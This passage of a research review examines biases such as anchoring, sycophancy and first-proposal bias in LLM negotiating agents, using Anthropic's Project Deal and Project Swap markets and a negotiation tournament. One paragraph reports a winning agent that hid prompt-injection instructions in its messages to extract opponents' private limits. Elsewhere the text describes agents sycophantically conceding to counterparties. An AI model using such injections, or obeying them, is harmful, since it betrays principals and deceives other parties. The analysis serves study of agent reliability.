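The same trade-off exists in negotiation, where a buyer who dismisses every claim loses deals with high-cost sellers. But the balanced training may not transfer directly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy whether a small model with this training would change its answer. The change depended on the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, not on how confident the messages sounded.

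Accepting any plausible claim is a good rule for trivia, because a model usually has enough information to rate the correct answer as more plausible. The rule is much less useful for a seller's private costs. If the real cost is 20 and the seller claims 50, the buyer may find both equally plausible. An agent following this rule would accept a well-chosen lie. Researchers could train an agent for negotiation by scoring its replies on the principal's final gain, in simulations where the software has access to each side's real limits and some of the sellers lie.

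### Deference between agents

When two untrained models discussed a question, the second usually adopted the first one's answer, even if it would have answered differently on its own. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore had the models answer separately before seeing each other's responses. This resembles anchoring on a first offer, except that the models shared a goal. Following a teammate who may know more can be sensible, but a seller benefits from naming a high number.

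The order of replies still mattered after the models had answered separately. When Llama-3.1-70B worked with the less accurate Llama-3.1-8B, the team did worse if the 70B model had gone first, because it was then also the first to respond to the other's answer. The difference between the two orders was 8.7 percentage points, or 82% of the gap between the models' accuracy when working alone. With balanced training for the 70B model, the difference fell to 2.1 points.

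An agent can lose by responding first as well as by hearing a number first. A buyer whose agent has made a careful valuation could still end up with a price based on a weaker agent's guess, just because its agent gave way first.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Anchoring, sycophancy and persuasion can all lead a buyer's agent to pay more after a seller's message. A researcher could tell them apart by writing the message and changing one part at a time. The table shows how each effect, acting alone, would be expected to change the buyer's next offer.

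| Change to the seller's message | Anchoring | Sycophancy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher number that the buyer knows is irrelevant | Higher offer | No change | No change |
| A warmer or more insistent tone | No change | Higher offer | No change |
| A better argument for the same price | No change | No change | Higher offer |

Anchoring also predicts that a number will affect the offer when the seller is hostile. To test anchoring against sycophancy, a researcher could compare a friendly message containing a low irrelevant number ("we've had this shop for 12 years, and it's lovely to meet you") with a hostile message containing a high one. Anchoring predicts a higher offer after the hostile message, while sycophancy predicts a higher offer after the friendly one.

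A rational buyer would ignore an irrelevant number but could respond to a change in tone or arguments, since both can carry information. To show that persuasion caused a mistake, a researcher would need to improve an argument's wording without adding evidence.

Yao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that mentioning an answer can sway a model even when nobody endorses it. Including the sentence "One of the listed options is B" made every model more likely to choose B, although the sentence makes no claim about which answer is correct. The effect was between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, so a persuasion study without this comparison may mistake the effect of mentioning an answer for the effect of arguing for it. In a negotiation, a seller's number can also shift a buyer's offer without the buyer repeating the number. Mentioning 500 might make a buyer more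 likely to write exactly 500, while anchoring would also move its offer from 400 to 450. The multiple-choice test can't distinguish between these effects.

The best evidence for sycophancy is that several models gave up firmly held answers as easily as loosely held ones once the user objected. The closest result in negotiation is the loss from informative wording in TERMS-Bench, but that loss is averaged over both friendly and threatening messages. Warm agents also did well in a negotiation competition, which is consistent with sycophancy but could have other explanations.

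There is less evidence about the quality of arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed that a model can learn to switch based on the plausibility it assigns to an answer, but they did not compare strong and weak arguments for the same answer. Arnold came closer by comparing messages based on evidence with messages based on intuition, but this wasn't a randomized test.

A transcript alone may not reveal which tendency produced a concession. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed forms of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the form 57.8% of the time, whereas the models' internal signals separated all three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. That separation may partly reflect differences between the situations, so researchers would have to check that it holds when the situation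 is the same before using it to explain an agent's offer.

All three accounts can also apply to the same message. A seller might write, "As I've explained, 550 is the going rate, and I'd really love to make this work for you." The number could raise the buyer's estimate, the explanation could convince it that 550 really is the going rate, and the friendly insistence could make it concede more than its new estimate justifies.

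To measure each contribution, a researcher could test all eight combinations of a high or low number, a warm or cold tone, and a strong or weak argument. The effect of one factor may depend on another. For example, raising the seller's opening price by 30 might increase the buyer's offer by 5 when the seller is cold and by 15 when the seller is warm. Neither the number nor the tone alone would explain the extra 10.

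## Competitions and markets in which agents bargain

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Researchers have approximated these conditions by letting agents trade real belongings for their owners and by holding tournaments between agents that outsiders designed. Because the agents or their owners usually chose the opening prices in these studies, a high opening price followed by a high final price is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove it.

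### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods in which Claude agents did all the bargaining. The participants were 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers shaped their agents' system prompts. The agents then traded on Slack, where the software picked agents at random to post a listing, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

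Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. Only one was real, meaning that people exchanged the actual goods afterward. Every agent in that version used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A second version also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew that the models differed.

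The same people offered the same goods in every version, so Anthropic could compare prices for one item under different models.

| Comparison for the same item | Difference in price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus sells instead of Haiku (44 items, the two mixed versions) | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Opus sells instead of Haiku (all four versions) | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus buys instead of Haiku (all four versions) | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

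These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Some of the advantage may come from finding better trading partners, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

Comparing average prices without matching the items makes the gap look bigger. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 estimate for buyers, and much of the excess could come from Haiku and Opus agents buying different things.

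Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 about model size and negotiating ability. But larger models' advantage doesn't show what the smaller ones do wrong. Haiku buyers could pay more because the seller's opening price raises their offers, because they concede in bigger steps, or because they stop looking too soon.

### A ruby and a broken bicycle

One participant's lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $35 when Haiku was. Opus had asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and a buyer bargained it down. The owner gave one interview for all four versions of the market, so the two models apparently set different asking prices from the same instructions.

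Opus opened higher than Haiku and sold at a higher price, as anchoring predicts. But Opus sold for more than its $60 asking price, which competition between buyers explains better than a pull towards that number. Haiku's low opening could also have cost the owner money without influencing anyone's judgment. If only one buyer is interested, that buyer can accept the asking price, so a seller who asks for $40 will rarely get more.

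A broken folding bicycle also sold twice between the same two people, for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic published the $65 negotiation, in which both agents were Opus. The buyer's agent, playing a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request, said it could pay up to $100 for any bike. The seller's agent asked for about $75 and mentioned that the bike needed work. The buyer's agent agreed that $75 was fair for a bike in good shape, but pointed out the defects and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

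The buyer's agent accepted $75 as the price of a sound bike and argued only about how much to take off, although the seller had given no evidence that a sound ten-year-old folding bike was worth that much. It also called its own $55 "the middle" without ever naming the lower figure that would have put $55 in the middle.

The last step can be explained without bias, because $65 is exactly halfway between $75 and $55. The exchange doesn't show how much the asking price influenced the buyer's offer of $55. The buyer's announcement of a $100 budget complicates the case further, since it gives the seller good reason to ask for more.

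### What aggressive instructions were worth

Some participants wanted their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, while others wanted them to bargain hard. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item on average, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

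This suggests that a high asking price earns sellers money but a tough manner doesn't. Each extra dollar in the asking price was associated with about 23 cents more in the final price. That increase can't be treated as the effect of asking for more, because the sellers chose their asking prices. Aggressive sellers and other sellers were also always selling different goods, since each person's instructions stayed the same in all four versions.

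The buyers' results are a slightly better test, because low first offers should pull prices down if they anchor sellers. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Buyers with aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.778). That p-value implies a margin of error of about ±$4, so the data are compatible with a saving of $3 per item, a quarter of the median price. An aggressive instruction also doesn't guarantee a low first offer. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), cited by Anthropic, found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

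Comparing the two Opus-only versions of the market could give a better estimate of the opening price's effect, because many items came up for sale in both with the same owner, instructions and model. If the seller's agent asked $60 for an item in one version and $50 in the other, the item's quality can't explain the difference, and much of it may be chance. An analyst could then check how much of that $10 remained in the final price, though this wouldn't isolate bias.

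### Worse deals that owners didn't notice

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four versions without knowing which was real. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, also on a seven-point scale, was 0.217 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

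In *Project Deal*, Anthropic concludes that people represented by weaker agents may not realize they are worse off. Takenami and colleagues had found something similar among simulated buyers, whose satisfaction barely changed when they paid more.

However, with only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. People were also judging a collection of goods, and someone pleased with a snowboard may have noticed overpaying by $3 and not cared. The fairness averages are even harder to interpret. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an agent that overpaid when buying and undercharged when selling could still score 4 on average, because the two kinds of bad deal would cancel out.

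A principal would notice the loss more easily by comparing the price with what another agent got for the same item. Anthropic could do this, but an ordinary customer can't. Better agents may also cost more. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that OpenAI offers its "dots", personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers to two paid ChatGPT plans.

### Books instead of prices

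Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) reported a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices exchanged books. Each of the 201 participants brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor.

The participants also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its participant. An agent's ranking agreed with its participant's on 61% of pairs of books, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would match 22 or 23. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. It also found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, and less because of how they traded. An agent with so little information has few grounds for rejecting another agent's pitch for a book, even if it bargains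 well.

Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to look out for everyone else, so that each person went home with a book. Clubic reports that these cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet the ruthless agents' advantage was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a figure from Anthropic's results that Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* also cites.

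Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised an agent's score by 0.12, six times the benefit of being ruthless. But the scores came from Claude's rankings of the books, which often differed from the participants' own, so the actual benefit to participants could be smaller.

In a transcript, an agent that gives up a preferred book to help someone else can look just like one that a persuasive counterparty has talked into a bad trade. Here the cooperative agents conceded more often because they were following their instructions. An evaluation that counted every such concession as sycophancy would penalize agents for following its own instructions.

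*Project Swap* can't show whether an opening price anchors an agent, because its exchange had no prices. Similar reruns of a market with prices could show this if only one seller's asking price changed between runs.

### Warm agents in a tournament

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues organized an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The agents played over 180,000 negotiations in several scenarios, including employment contracts and leases. MIT Sloan describes the format as a massive round-robin tournament. Because agents meet a wide range of opponents, a good score is less likely to come from a lucky draw than it would be in a handful of games.

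Warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones, according to Realtid. In *Project Swap*, ruthless agents did slightly better, but Anthropic's cooperative agents had instructions to care about other people's results. A warm agent in the tournament could be friendly while still trying to get as much as possible for itself.

The entrants wrote the prompts, so the researchers did not assign the agents' warmth or opening offers. An entrant who made an agent warm may also have written better instructions about when to concede and when to ask questions, so the association between warmth and success doesn't show how much a friendlier tone alone would help an agent.

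Warmth could also raise scores without making opponents concede more, if warm agents close more deals. For example, with 20 units at stake, a ruthless agent that takes 14 but reaches a deal half the time earns 7 on average, while a warm agent that takes 10 and reaches a deal 90% of the time earns 9.

In negotiations over several issues, a warm agent may learn more about what the other side wants and find better trades. Its opponents may also be sycophantic, making larger concessions because the agent is pleasant to them.

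One of the most effective agents used prompt injection, according to Clubic, hiding instructions in its messages that led opponents to reveal private information. An agent that obeys such a message does more than believe a false market rate, because it treats the counterparty's text as orders from its principal. A seller that learns a buyer's limit is 60 can ask for 59 and refuse to go lower. The buyer would then pay close to the opening offer. In a table of first offers and final prices, this would look like strong anchoring, although the leaked limit caused it.

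### The first proposal and the first number

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces a simulated market from Microsoft in which assistants deal with services on a large scale. Frontier models came close to the best total outcome when the search for suitable partners was ideal, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality.

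An agent that accepts the first proposal it receives has a different bias from one that lets the number in that proposal influence its own offers. Suppose three firms quote 90, 80 and 70 for the same repair, in that order. A buyer's agent with a first-proposal bias accepts 90 without seriously considering the others. An anchored agent might read all three and choose the cheapest firm, but offer it 65 instead of the 60 it would have offered after a lower first quote.

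A first-proposal bias rewards the seller that answers fastest, while anchoring on a high first quote can help sellers that answer later. A price of 80 looks cheap after a quote of 90, so the fastest seller might lose the sale by asking for too much.

Accepting an early proposal can also be sensible if waiting is costly. Suppose quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100, and the buyer can return to the first quote, p, after seeing another. The next quote is lower with probability (p − 60)/40, and when it is lower, it saves (p − 60)/2 on average. The expected saving from waiting for one more quote is therefore

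(p − 60)/40 × (p − 60)/2 = (p − 60)² / 80

which is 1.25 when the first quote is 70 and 11.25 when it is 90. If waiting costs 2, the buyer should accept 70 at once but wait after hearing 90. An agent that accepts both equally readily is paying too little attention to the number, whereas an anchored agent gives it too much weight.

A researcher could measure the first-proposal bias by shuffling the order in which the same three quotes arrive. Testing for anchoring would require keeping the order fixed, changing only the first price, and looking at what the agent then offers the other firms. The finding in *Magentic Marketplace* is about speed and quality, so it is evidence of first-proposal bias but doesn't show that the opening number influences later offers.

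The remedies differ too. Software could collect proposals for an hour before showing them to the agent in random order, which would stop sellers from gaining an advantage by replying quickly. But a quote of 90 in that list could still anchor the agent.

*Project Deal* could help show whether first-proposal bias also appears when the goods and owners are real. The software chose at random which agent acted next, so chance partly determined who could answer a listing first. If the first agent to reply got the item much more often than later ones offering the same price, that would suggest the bias. Several buyers pushed up the price of the ruby, so the Opus agent selling it at least didn't settle for the first bid.

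### How wary an agent should be

Developers also have to decide how much an agent should trust the other side. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was seeking advice from law firms on how agents should negotiate. The account, relayed in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, cites people familiar with Anthropic's thinking. The company wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and how often an agent should check with its user. It is also considering how an agent should judge other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious of them. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

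An agent that is too suspicious can lose good deals for its principal, and how much it should trust a counterparty depends on the statement. It could reasonably believe a seller who describes a bicycle's defects, since doing so makes the bicycle less attractive, but doubt the same seller's claim that another buyer is waiting. A single setting for how wary the agent is would treat both statements alike.

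Anthropic has also considered digitally signed documents that would confirm a user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. The newspaper Realtid compares these to a power of attorney. It also reports that the *Project Swap* researchers raised the possibility of certifying agents, as regulators do with human brokers and advisers, and testing whether an agent has understood its client.

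If a signed document reliably committed a seller's agent never to misstate its costs, a buyer could give much more weight to the statement "my costs are 50", even without seeing an invoice. The commitment would not prevent a high opening price, because a seller whose costs are 20 can ask for 70 without saying anything false.
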